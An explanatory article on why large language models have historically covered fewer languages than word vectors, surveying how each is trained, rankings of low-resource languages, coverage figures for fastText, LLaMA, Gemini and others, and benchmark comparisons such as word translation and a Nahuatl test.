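# Why large language models cover fewer languages than word vectors, and what that means for speakers of low-resource languages

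## How word vectors and large language models learn a language

Word vectors and large language models both turn human language into a form that a computer can work with, but word vectors, the older method, covered many more languages. Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023) report in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models* that FastText, a word-vector program from Facebook, came with ready-made vectors for 294 languages, while the large language models XGLM and LLaMA supported 30 and 20 languages respectively.

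A word vector, or static word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence. A program learns it from the words that occur near that word. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then answer questions, translate and write. Li and colleagues suggested that LLMs cover fewer languages because each added language requires more training text and usually a larger model, and so more computing power. They presented this as intuitive and did not measure it. Facebook produced the word vectors with the long list of languages and, by then called Meta, also built XGLM and LLaMA, the two LLMs with short lists. Developers list far more languages for newer models, but word vectors and LLMs still learn in the same basic ways, so an explanation of the gap has to start with how they learn.

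### Word vectors

The usual method of learning word vectors is skip-gram. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues made it fast enough for very large texts. A skip-gram program moves through a text one word at a time and tries to predict each word's neighbours. If it looks two words to either side, the neighbours of "mended" in "The fisherman mended his torn net" are "the", "fisherman", "his" and "torn".

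Every word starts with random numbers. For the pair "mended" and "torn", the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives a score, s. It then draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, say "parliament" and "seventeen", and scores "mended" against those too. Finally it nudges all the numbers so as to make this sum smaller:

log(1 + e^(−s(mended, torn))) + log(1 + e^(s(mended, parliament))) + log(1 + e^(s(mended, seventeen)))

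The first term shrinks as the score of the true neighbour rises. The other two shrink as the scores of the random words fall. At a score of 0 each term is about 0.69, and once "torn" reaches a score of 3 its term is down to 0.05. Each step therefore pulls the vectors of true neighbours together and pushes those of random words apart. (Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for its turns in the centre and one for its turns as a neighbour.)

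Without the random words, the program would have to compare "mended" with every word in the vocabulary at each step, and there can be millions. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words were enough for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones, and a single machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day.

"Mended" and "repaired" get similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts, even if they never appear next to each other. Some relations between words can be expressed as arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result closest to the vector for "Paris". Researchers use such analogies to test word vectors. Training word vectors requires only running text, with no dictionary or human annotation. The main weakness of the method is that "net" has the same vector whether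 it refers to fishing nets or net profits.

Plain skip-gram also treats every spelling as a separate word. This matters little in English, but Finnish nouns have fifteen cases and most French verbs have more than forty forms, and many of these forms are so rare that the program learns almost nothing about them. FastText, which Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues described in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016), builds each word from fragments. In the paper's example, "where", the program marks the beginning and end of the word and cuts out every run of three to six characters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the runs of three as `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`. The whole word counts as one more fragment. Each fragment has its own vector, and the word's vector is their sum, so even a word that never occurred in the training text gets a usable vector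 if its fragments did.

In Czech, accuracy on grammatical analogies rose from 52.8% with plain skip-gram to 77.8% with word fragments. On analogies about meaning, the fragments helped little or not at all, and in German they lowered accuracy by four points. More important for smaller languages, fastText trained on only 5% of German Wikipedia correlated better with human judgements on one test of word similarity (0.66) than an older whole-word method trained on all of it (0.62).

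Five per cent of German Wikipedia is still more text than all of Hindi Wikipedia. In *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) counted nearly 1.4 billion running words in the 2017 German edition and 40 million in the Hindi one. Five per cent of the German total is roughly 70 million.

### Large language models

An LLM begins with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. The tokenizer takes its list of tokens from a sample of text, so words common in the sample tend to stay whole, while words from a language with little text in the sample tend to break into many pieces.

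A large language model is trained to predict the next token in a text. Given "The fisherman mended his torn", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives 2% to "net", the word that actually follows. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training changes, so that "net" would get a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, is the first and most expensive. Because the model's internal numbers for "net" depend on the words before it, the word no longer has the same representation in "fishing net" and "net profit".

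A pretrained model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses. This second stage can cover fewer languages than the first. Google's mT5, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, learned from text in 101 languages, but the instruction data used to turn it into its successor, mT0, covered only 46. Most low-resource languages have too few instruction examples. When Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, adapted a model to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori, they therefore translated a large share of their examples from bigger languages.

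### Separate vectors and shared parameters

Grave and colleagues trained their 157 sets of word vectors separately, one for each language. They used a language identification program to sort a large web crawl line by line, added text from Wikipedia, and applied the same training method to each language's text. Adding a language therefore took one more training run, and a poor result in Hindi, for example, could not affect the French vectors.

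Because each language's vectors are learned separately, the vectors of different languages are unrelated. A computer can't use the vector for English "net" to find French "filet" until the two languages are aligned. Li and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a program learns a transformation for each language that maps its vectors into a common space, often with the help of a starter dictionary. The program then translates a word by choosing its nearest neighbour in the other language.

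An LLM has one set of parameters for all its languages, so a Hindi sentence in the training data changes the same numbers as a French one. This makes cross-lingual transfer possible, where training on one language improves the model in another. In 2020, such transfer was the main source of hope for smaller languages. Earlier systems needed examples with human-made answers in every language, but the new multilingual models seemed to need them in only some languages, plus raw text in the rest.

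There is some direct evidence that languages share parts of a model. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) mapped which parts of a model matter when it makes a verb agree with its subject, and compared the maps across languages. The maps were similar among languages that conjugate their verbs, more so in some model families than in others. This overlap is consistent with transfer, but it does not by itself prove that a model got better at one language because of another.

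Sharing a model also has drawbacks. All the languages have to fit into a fixed number of parameters, which limits how well the model can learn each one. Unlike a maker of word vectors, the developer has to choose the mix of languages before an expensive training run begins, or pay for more training afterwards.

### Low-resource languages

Researchers apply the label "low-resource" freely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, shows that this happens because papers use the label to mean different things. Some mean a lack of data, while others mean a lack of software, trained linguists, official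 standing, or any say for the speakers in what gets built.

From here on, "low-resource language" means a language with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a Stanford HAI white paper, gives Swahili and Burmese as examples and adds that the data they do have is often of poor quality.

The best-known ranking comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, in which Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by their labelled data and unlabelled text. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added the answers a program should learn, such as translations or grammatical tags. For labelled data, they counted each language's datasets in two catalogues, regardless of size. For unlabelled text, they counted its Wikipedia pages.

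| Class | Resources in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the Left-Behinds | Virtually no text of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, the Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, the Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3, the Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
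| 4, the Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, the Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 and 1 hold 97% of the languages and, on these figures, two billion speakers. Few speakers and little text often go together, but not always. Amharic, a class 2 language in Ethiopia, has 22 million speakers according to Joshi and colleagues. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 18 megabytes of text for the Amharic Wikipedia and 10.7 gigabytes for the English one, about 600 times as much. On the wider web, Zamir and colleagues found very little text in Saraiki and Kituba, which have millions of speakers, but plenty in Icelandic, which has few.

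Wikipedia is a narrow basis for a ranking, and the classes are older than today's LLMs. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3, with Swahili and the rest below it. It proposes adjusting the classes by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Zamir and colleagues did something similar, counting words in a cleaned collection drawn from that archive and setting up four tiers. The lowest tier ends at 5 million words, and the highest begins at 100 billion.

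The old classes have nevertheless held up fairly well as a ranking. Massoud and Ahmadi scored languages from 0 to 100 based on the texts, models, tests, grammars and dictionaries available for them. In 96.2% of pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class had the higher score. But languages in the same class can differ widely, and scores in class 0 ranged from 0 to 60. Researchers still use the classes, often in simplified form. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource.

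Some languages seem to have less text than they do because of how people label it. Massoud and Ahmadi's source lists about 250 million Malay speakers, which includes speakers of a whole continuum of related varieties, but Malay scores only 24. Developers label most of the text from that continuum "Indonesian", which ranks eleventh in the world.

### Named, trained and working coverage

A claim that a model "supports" a language can mean at least three things. Named coverage means the developer lists the language. Trained coverage means the training data include the language. *The Art of Asking* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, uses "supported" in this sense. Working coverage means the model does a stated task well in the language. The rest of the text distinguishes these three because a language can easily have the first two without the third.

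Asking a large language model which languages it supports does not give a reliable answer. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) found that no major provider publishes a complete list, so in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* they put the question to five leading models in 20 different wordings. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording. The researchers then had it write a sentence in each language it had listed and checked the results with a language-recognition program. English was the only language that passed in all 20 rounds.

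How well a model handles a language also depends on the task. The same researchers had the models translate between English and about 200 other languages, and scored the results by their overlap with reference translations. GPT-5.4, the best of the five, averaged 45 when translating into English and 35 when translating out of it. Speakers of a poorly covered language may get no warning that a model's output is bad. On most tasks, the models attempted an answer more than 94% of the time, and they produced bad output much more often than they refused.

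Most languages have no test, so nobody can check their working coverage. Massoud and Ahmadi found 210 of the world's 8,168 documented languages in nine multilingual test collections.

The same caution applies to word vectors. The 294 languages of fastText are those for which vectors were trained and published. Grave and colleagues released vectors for 157 languages but could test only ten, because the others lacked test material. Accuracy on analogies averaged 67% across those ten languages but was 32% in Hindi.

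## How many languages each technology covers

In 2017, Facebook released the word vectors for 294 languages that Li and colleagues compared with LLaMA and XGLM, along with a version of fastText small enough to run on a smartphone. All the training text came from Wikipedia, according to fastText's download page, *Wiki word vectors*. The languages include Abkhazian, Afar and Anglo-Saxon, and most of them had small Wikipedias.

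### The text behind the word vectors

Grave and colleagues found that in September 2017 only 28 languages had Wikipedias of more than 100 million words, and 82 had Wikipedias of more than 10 million. About 212 of the 294 sets of vectors were therefore trained on less than 10 million words each, roughly the length of a hundred novels.

Results for Hindi suggest that such vectors were poor. The Hindi Wikipedia, at 40 million words, was larger than those 212. Yet when Grave and colleagues trained Hindi vectors on it with fastText's default settings, as in the 2017 release, the vectors solved only 10.6% of the analogies, against 61% in German. Better settings raised the Hindi score to 16%, and adding text from the web doubled that.

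Facebook's second release, in 2018, covered 157 languages, about half as many. The language detector that sorted its web text could recognise only 176.

The longest list of languages comes from Dufter, Zhao and colleagues (2018). In *Embedding Learning Through Multilingual Concept Induction*, they learned vectors for 1,259 languages from 1,664 translations of the New Testament. They trained on 6,458 verses, which come to under 150,000 words in the King James Version. The German Wikipedia was more than 9,000 times as large.

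In so short a text most words are too rare for a program to learn much from their neighbours. Dufter and colleagues relied instead on the fact that a given verse means much the same in every translation:

1. They chose ten "pivot" languages with few distinct word forms, among them Tok Pisin and Bislama, two creole languages of the Pacific.
2. A program matched words across translations. Words that keep turning up in the same verses probably translate each other.
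3. Where words from at least three pivot languages all translated one another, the program grouped them into a concept, such as "water". A word from any other language joined the concept if it matched at least 60% of the words in it.
4. A standard word-vector program then learned from pairs of words and concepts, in place of pairs of neighbouring words.

This method, one of several they tried, puts all the languages into one common space from the start, so the vectors need no alignment. Testing the vectors was harder because most of the languages have no test material. Dufter and colleagues took an English word, found the nearest word in the other language, then found the English word nearest to that. They counted a return to the starting word as a success, but conceded that this doesn't prove the word in the middle was a good translation. The vocabulary is also limited to that of the New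 Testament, which has no word for "vaccine" or "password". In a follow-up, *Multilingual Embeddings Jointly Induced from Contexts and Concepts* (2018), three of the same researchers, Dufter, Zhao and Schütze, applied a simpler method to the same collection.

Word vectors can therefore cover 157 languages, 294 or 1,259, depending on how little text their makers will accept.

### Language models up to 2023 and today

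Among the language models that Li and colleagues tested, the newer ones covered fewer languages. mT5 (2021) covered 101, mGPT (2022) covered 60, and LLaMA (2023) covered 20. The gap between word vectors and language models depends heavily on which two are compared. The 294 vector sets outnumber LLaMA's languages almost fifteen to one, but the 157 better-trained sets outnumber mT5's languages by only about three to two.

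Today's developers publish figures that count different things. Google lists 109 languages that all its Gemini models can understand, including Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced, and the list includes Krio, Dhivehi and Meiteilon. The first two generations of Gemma, Google's smaller open models, supported only English, while Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a model description from 2026, lists over 140 languages. FriendliAI's *Models Overview*, which contains a fuller version of the Gemma 4 documentation, lists pretraining on more than 140 languages but "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35. The model was therefore pretrained on about four times as many languages as its developers expect it to handle without further work.

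The usual figure for ChatGPT is 59, the number of languages a user can select in the settings, according to OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*. Hebrew, Hausa and Yoruba are not on the list, but users can still type in them. CircleID's *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?*, an opinion piece of August 2026, cites this figure as evidence that popular AI tools support fewer than 1% of the world's roughly 7,100 living languages. But OpenAI gives no number for the models themselves. It tells developers that the models are optimised for English, learned from multilingual data and accept prompts in any language.

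Claude similarly has menus in ten languages, and Anthropic tells users they can chat in any language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives test scores for 15 languages, including English, and says that Claude works in "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters". Unicode, the standard that gives each written character a number, covers nearly every script in use, so the statement is very broad and almost impossible to check.

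Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, is the exception among recent models. Its training data span more than 1,000 languages.

| Technology | Year | Languages | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText vectors, Wikipedia only | 2017 | 294 | Published sets of vectors |
| fastText vectors, Wikipedia and web | 2018 | 157 | Published sets of vectors |
| Vectors from the New Testament | 2018 | 1,259 | Languages in the training text |
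| mT5 | 2021 | 101 | Languages in the training text |
| mGPT | 2022 | 60 | Languages in the training text |
| XGLM | 2022 | 30 | Languages in the training text |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 20 | Languages the developer supports |
| Apertus | 2025 | Over 1,000 | Languages in the training text |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Over 140 | Languages in the training text; over 35 supported out of the box |
| Gemini | 2026 | 109 | Languages the developer lists |
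| ChatGPT | 2026 | 59 | Languages in the settings menu |
| Claude | 2026 | No list | Published scores for 15 |

The 2023 claim still holds for the named coverage of Gemini and Gemma 4, since neither has a list as long as fastText's 294 languages. The gap is much smaller than it was, and Gemma 4's list is nearly as long as that of the 157 better-trained vector sets. Claude and the GPT models have no list to compare. The claim is false for the trained coverage of Apertus, which was trained on more than three times as many languages as the 2017 vectors. Among word vectors, only the Bible vectors cover a similar number. Working coverage can't be compared from lists, and most of the old vectors were never tested.

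Technologies that produce vectors don't always cover more languages than large language models. Google lists 101 languages for the embedding models it sells, which turn whole passages into vectors for uses such as search, and 109 for Gemini.

### Models on Hugging Face

Developers' lists leave out the thousands of smaller models that universities, companies and volunteers build for particular languages. Many of these are shared on Hugging Face, the main website for models and datasets. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly the site's models and datasets are spread across 6,003 languages that have at least one documented word and a known location. The counts for each language come from archived copies of Hugging Face's language page for each December from 2020 to 2025. They include speech recognition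 and other specialised software as well as large language models.

If the languages are ranked by number of models, the counts roughly follow a power law:

number of models = C / k^α

Here k is a language's rank, C is a constant and α sets how steeply the numbers fall. Under Zipf's law, α is 1, so the tenth language has a tenth as many models as the first. Occhini and colleagues found that one curve didn't fit the data, so they used two, with α at 0.89 for the top languages and 1.69 for those further down. The curves cross near rank 116, at Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. The number of models falls by a factor of about 8 between ranks 10 and 100, and by a factor of about 49 between ranks 150 and 1,500.

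Nearly all the languages above the crossing point are official languages of a state or an international body, and schools, publishers and government offices produce text in them. English is above even the upper curve, with roughly ten times as many models as its rank predicts.

The researchers also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.910. This measure of inequality would be 0 if every language had the same number of models and close to 1 if one language had them all.

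Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for only 30% of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304, with both quantities on logarithmic scales). A language with ten times as many speakers tends to have only about twice as many models. Leaving out the twenty most spoken languages barely changes the relationship.

Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has 85 million speakers and ten models. Most of the languages with unexpectedly many models are European, among them Finnish, several Sámi languages, and the dead languages Latin and Old English. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to the European Union's support for minority languages and, in the case of the dead languages, to academic prestige and copyright-free texts. National wealth does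 not guarantee coverage. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of Australia's.

### What the counts measure

Igbo and Breton have the same number of uploads, but Google's list of languages officially supported by Gemini includes Igbo and not Breton, so upload counts evidently don't measure official support.

An upload is a sign of effort, but the model may be excellent, a failed experiment or a slight variation on an existing English model. Occhini and colleagues accept this, and say that no measure on such a scale could establish quality. As a check, they looked for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They searched 7,417 papers on datasets and benchmarks from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for the names of the 6,003 languages. With the languages ranked by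 number of models, the chance that a language had any benchmark fell below one half at rank 196. The search was deliberately strict, so it may have missed tests for some languages.

The check makes it unlikely that the concentration is specific to Hugging Face. It can't show that models for the leading languages are better, because benchmarks also reflect researchers' attention and the study did not compare scores.

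Multilingual models make the counts harder to interpret, since a single upload may carry the labels of hundreds of languages. Occhini and colleagues worried that a handful of such models could make small languages look better served than they are, so they repeated the count using only models and datasets labelled with a single language. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.910 to 0.966. But a person needs only one good model, however many other languages it handles. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba on one test of general knowledge. The second count leaves out multilingual models, which may serve a Yoruba speaker best, so the higher Gini coefficient doesn't show that the speaker is worse off.

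A language's size is also a poor guide to its presence online under a measure that depends less on uploads. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) gives 7,613 languages two scores. The first, for strength in daily life, is based on the number of native speakers and on whether parents pass the language on. The second, for presence online, combines the Hugging Face counts with web pages, Wikipedia articles and language archives. The paper's example is Javanese, which has over 69 million speakers but much less digital text than Icelandic.

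Khanna and Li class 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", strong in daily life but nearly absent online, and describe them as having millions of speakers. Their method doesn't support that description, because a language qualifies by scoring above the median for strength and below the median for online presence, and neither condition requires a million speakers. Because the online cutoff is a median, about half of all languages will always count as weak online, however much text they gain.

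### Whether the divide is widening

Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide between languages is widening exponentially. It is certainly growing in absolute numbers. English gained as many as 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia and Kwangali in Namibia, gained an average of about four a year.

However, absolute gaps grow in almost anything that expands. Suppose English goes from 50,000 models to 100,000 in a year and a small language goes from 2 to 6. The gap nearly doubles, but the small language gains relative to English because its number of models triples. To show that the distribution itself became more unequal, the researchers would need a Gini coefficient or a value of α for each year, but they did not publish either.

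They did publish a yearly figure for how far the counts stray from an exact Zipf curve. For models, it rose from 0.42 in 2020 to 1.13 in 2023, then fell to 0.67 in 2024. For datasets, it fell from 0.80 in 2023 to 0.13 in 2024. These falls are hard to reconcile with a steadily accelerating trend, but they don't prove that the divide narrowed. Zipf's law already describes a very unequal distribution, so the counts can move closer to it and remain just as unequal.

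The study's account of English also weakens the claim. Occhini and colleagues call English "overresourced" because it has so many capable models that another adds little. If so, 50,000 more English models widen the gap in uploads but do little to widen the gap in what speakers can do. Meanwhile, products have been listing more languages. Gemma, for example, went from English alone to more than 140. The evidence supports a very large gap and a ranking of languages that has stayed much the same from year to year, but it doesn't establish that the gap is growing in proportion.

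The researchers also compared the spread of conversational AI with that of earlier technologies. For each year from 2020 to 2024 they added up the speakers of every language that at least one openly available chatbot covered. To the totals they fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve often used for the adoption of new products:

L(t) = A·e^(−B·e^(−Ct))

A is the ceiling, B shifts the curve in time and C sets the speed of growth. Mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all started slowly and then sped up. Chatbots had almost no slow start. The researchers call this pattern "hyper-growth" and attribute it to companies adding many languages at once.

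Part of the difference is probably that the curves count different things. The mobile phone figures count people once they get a phone. The chatbot figures count all the speakers of a language from the day one chatbot covers it, even if none of them use it, and count people who speak several languages several times. The chatbot curve therefore shows how quickly named coverage spread, but is a poor measure of use.

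### The EQUATE readiness index

Occhini and colleagues also wanted to know where new language technology would be easiest to build. Their Language AI Readiness Index, EQUATE, scores each of the 6,003 languages in three areas:

- **AI resources:** web text, translated sentences, recordings, keyboards and grammars.
- **Digital infrastructure:** internet access, connection speeds, and household computers and phones.
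- **Social and economic conditions:** education, income, literacy and the distance to the nearest university.

Most measurements are scaled from 0.01 to 1. A weighted geometric mean combines them within each area, and a second geometric mean combines the three areas. The weights come from surveys of 28 experts in language technology and 20 in how people use and adopt technology. A geometric mean penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their geometric mean is 0.43. Yes-or-no features, such as a national cybersecurity law, reduce the final score if they are absent.

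By this measure, more than a thousand languages that AI doesn't already serve well have the foundations for language technology. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or other tools. The researchers also single out Darija, or Moroccan Arabic, which has little digital text but good enough infrastructure. More than 90% of Morocco's roughly 40 million people speak it, but developers tend to build for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

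In a separate analysis, the strongest single predictor of the number of models was whether the language has a Bible translation. Its coefficient was 3.29, against 1.69 for the number of speakers. Bible translations do provide training text, as the vectors for 1,259 languages show. But a language with a Bible usually also has an established spelling and people who read it, so the translation itself may explain only part of the association.

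The scores for small languages are less precise than they look, because the index places each language at a single point on the map and gives it the income, schooling and internet speed of the surrounding region. A poor minority in a prosperous region can therefore look readier than it is. Where a region has no data, the researchers use the average for the rest of the country or figures from another country at a similar level of development. A high readiness score also means only that language tools are feasible. Occhini and colleagues stress that the community may not want them, and that the only way to find out is to work with its speakers.

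## Word vectors and language models tested on the same tasks

Word vectors' wider language coverage is useful only if the vectors work in the extra languages. Few researchers have tested word vectors and neural language models on the same tasks, and those few mostly chose languages that both already covered.

### Translating single words

Li and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, on bilingual lexicon induction, the task of finding a word's translation without a dictionary. For example, the correct Catalan translation of the Hungarian word "macska" (cat) is "gat". They tested 18 language models from five families, the largest with 13 billion parameters, against two vector-based methods. Each direction of translation had about 2,000 test words, and only each system's first guess counted.

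Both vector-based methods used known word pairs to align the vectors of the two languages. The language models received five known pairs as examples, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The Hungarian word macska in Catalan is". LLaMA-13B was the strongest of the language models.

| Languages | Known pairs | VecMap (vectors only) | ContrastiveBLI (vectors and mBERT) | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
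| English, French, German, Italian, Russian | 5,000 | 51.0% | 56.7% | 60.2% |
| The same five | 1,000 | 46.7% | 53.7% | 57.9% |
| The same five | None | 46.6% | Not possible | 48.7% |
| Bulgarian, Catalan, Hungarian | 1,000 | 37.3% | 43.4% | 40.7% |
| The same three | None | 36.8% | Not possible | 28.8% |

LLaMA won in the five large languages but lost to ContrastiveBLI in the three smaller ones. ContrastiveBLI combines fastText vectors with information from mBERT, a small neural model pretrained on many languages, so these results don't compare language models with vectors alone. VecMap, which uses only vectors, beat LLaMA only when neither had any known pairs to work from.

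LLaMA also had help from word vectors. For each test word, the researchers used fastText to pick the five known words closest in meaning as examples. For the Croatian "gušter" (lizard), the examples were five other animals, which probably narrowed the model's search. With examples picked at random from the 5,000 pairs, LLaMA's score in the large languages fell from 60.2% to 56.9%, almost the same as ContrastiveBLI's.

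Li and colleagues picked three of the 15 lower-resource languages in the test collection, choosing ones that most of their models could handle. These languages were not very small. Bulgarian and Hungarian are national languages, and LLaMA officially supported all three. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the languages that only word vectors covered.

### Newer and larger models

The advantage of vectors in the smaller languages did not last long. In *Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation*, Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2024) had a language model make its own examples. The model first translated thousands of common words without examples, then translated the answers back. The researchers kept only the pairs where this produced the original word, and used them as examples for the test.

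In Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian, this raised LLaMA-2-13B from 30.7% to 45.5%, compared with 39.3% for the best vector-based method. Much of the earlier deficit evidently came from how the researchers had prompted the model, rather than from gaps in its vocabulary. They tested GPT-4 only on pairs of large languages, where it averaged 58.4% with no examples in the prompt.

For languages with little text, the broadest test of word translation is *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025), which covers 2,746 languages. The best of six open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, translated 14.0% of words correctly into English and 3.6% from English. The marking was lenient and accepted inflected forms and, for answers in English, synonyms. Models sometimes repeated the word they were given. For example, one returned "hill" when prompted to translate "hill" into Yagaria, a language of Papua New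 Guinea.

Scores rose with the number of Wikipedia pages in a language, steeply at first and then more slowly. Some of the failures may be due to errors in the word lists, which Chang and Bafna describe as noisy for many languages. They didn't test word vectors, so their results can't show whether vectors would have done better. They also didn't test any model above 13 billion parameters.

The strongest current models have to be judged indirectly, by their translations of whole sentences. This is a reasonable guide because Chang and Bafna found that a model's word and sentence scores are correlated across languages (0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it). *M-GATE* (2026) gives normalised scores for sentence translation on a difficult set of examples. GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 in Quechua, 0.65 in Fijian and 0.78 in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, compared with 0.88 in Maltese. The older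 GPT-5 scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.61 in the first three, so recent models have improved quickly in languages with little text.

That progress varies greatly between models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) measured how well meaning survives when a model translates a text through a sequence of other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next best model on the African and South American sequences, Qwen3.5, scored 43.7.

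### A direct comparison in Nahuatl

Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico with about 1.65 million speakers, is one of the few low-resource languages in which researchers have compared word vectors directly with recent LLMs. In *Two New Context-Free Nahuatl Grammars for Automatic Corpora Expansion*, Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2025) wrote five sentences to compare with each of 30 original sentences. Five people agreed on a ranking of each set of five by closeness in meaning to the original, and each system then had to reproduce that ranking.

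The score was Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five sentences make ten pairs. A system that puts all ten in the right order scores 1, and random ordering averages 0.

The researchers trained fastText on 6.6 million words of Nahuatl, plus nearly two million artificial sentences that a program generated from a small hand-written grammar. At best, these vectors scored 0.54, meaning they put between seven and eight pairs in ten in the right order. Of eight LLMs tested in June 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 did better, while DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Grok 3 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse. The ready-made fastText vectors for Nahuatl scored 0.24, or about six pairs in ten.

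The test has only thirty sentences, and the published ranking uses each system's best result. The LLMs tested are also well behind today's. But the difference between the two sets of fastText vectors is large, and a second experiment supports it. In *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages?* (2026), Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues trained fastText on the same 6.6 million words without the artificial sentences. It averaged 0.459 over five runs. Training on ten copies of the text raised the average to 0.495, probably because this amounts to longer training. One such run took about 47 minutes on 8 to 12 processor cores.

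fastText had included Nahuatl for years, but its published vectors were poor. A small team with a better collection of text could replace them in under an hour. The researchers considered the same collection too small to train a neural model that takes context into account, which they estimated would need 10 to 100 million tokens.

### Similarity, sentiment and topics

*GrEmLin* is a more recent attempt to give smaller languages good vectors. Gurgurov, Kumar and Ostermann (2024) trained vectors for 87 mid- and low-resource languages on web text, and for 72 of them added information from ConceptNet, a multilingual network that links words by relations such as synonymy and translation. They compared the results with fastText and two neural encoders, XLM-R and E5. Encoders produce context-dependent vectors but don't generate text, so this was not a test against chatbots.

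| Task | Languages | GrEmLin, better of two versions | fastText | XLM-R | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (correlation with human ratings) | 4 | 0.393 | 0.407 | 0.034 | 0.183 |
| Sentiment (F1) | 23 | 0.805 | 0.781 | 0.778 | 0.857 |
| Inference (F1) | 5 | 0.442 | 0.421 | 0.458 | 0.545 |
| Topic (F1) | 57 | 0.566 | 0.529 | 0.591 | 0.779 |

F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The fastText average for topics leaves out four languages that have no score.

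The similarity test involves scoring how alike two words are, such as "lion" and "cat". Both kinds of word vector easily beat both encoders in Estonian, Hebrew, Welsh and Swahili. But the test favours word vectors because it uses single words, and encoders learn from whole sentences. The new vectors were no better on average than the old fastText ones. They were slightly ahead in three languages but well behind in Swahili.

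E5 scored higher on the other three tasks. To represent a sentence, Gurgurov and colleagues added up the vectors of its words, which discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" come out identical. This does little harm when judging whether a review is positive, and on that task the vectors came within about five points of E5. Word order matters more for inference, where the program must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the systems did badly on inference, partly because the researchers trained their classifier on only 2,490 examples instead of the nearly 400,000 in the usual training set.

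The topic results are the most relevant to low-resource languages because they cover many more of them. Where the vectors' vocabulary contained over 95% of the words in the test, *GrEmLin* averaged 0.735 and E5 0.863. Where it contained less than 80%, *GrEmLin* fell to 0.303 and E5 only to 0.672. In Wolof, a language of Senegal, *GrEmLin* scored 0.14 and E5 0.59. Some of the lowest scores, in Lao, Khmer and Burmese, may have more to do with how these languages are written, since they don't regularly put spaces between words. But overall, the vectors fell furthest behind E5 in the languages where a cheap alternative to large models would be most useful.

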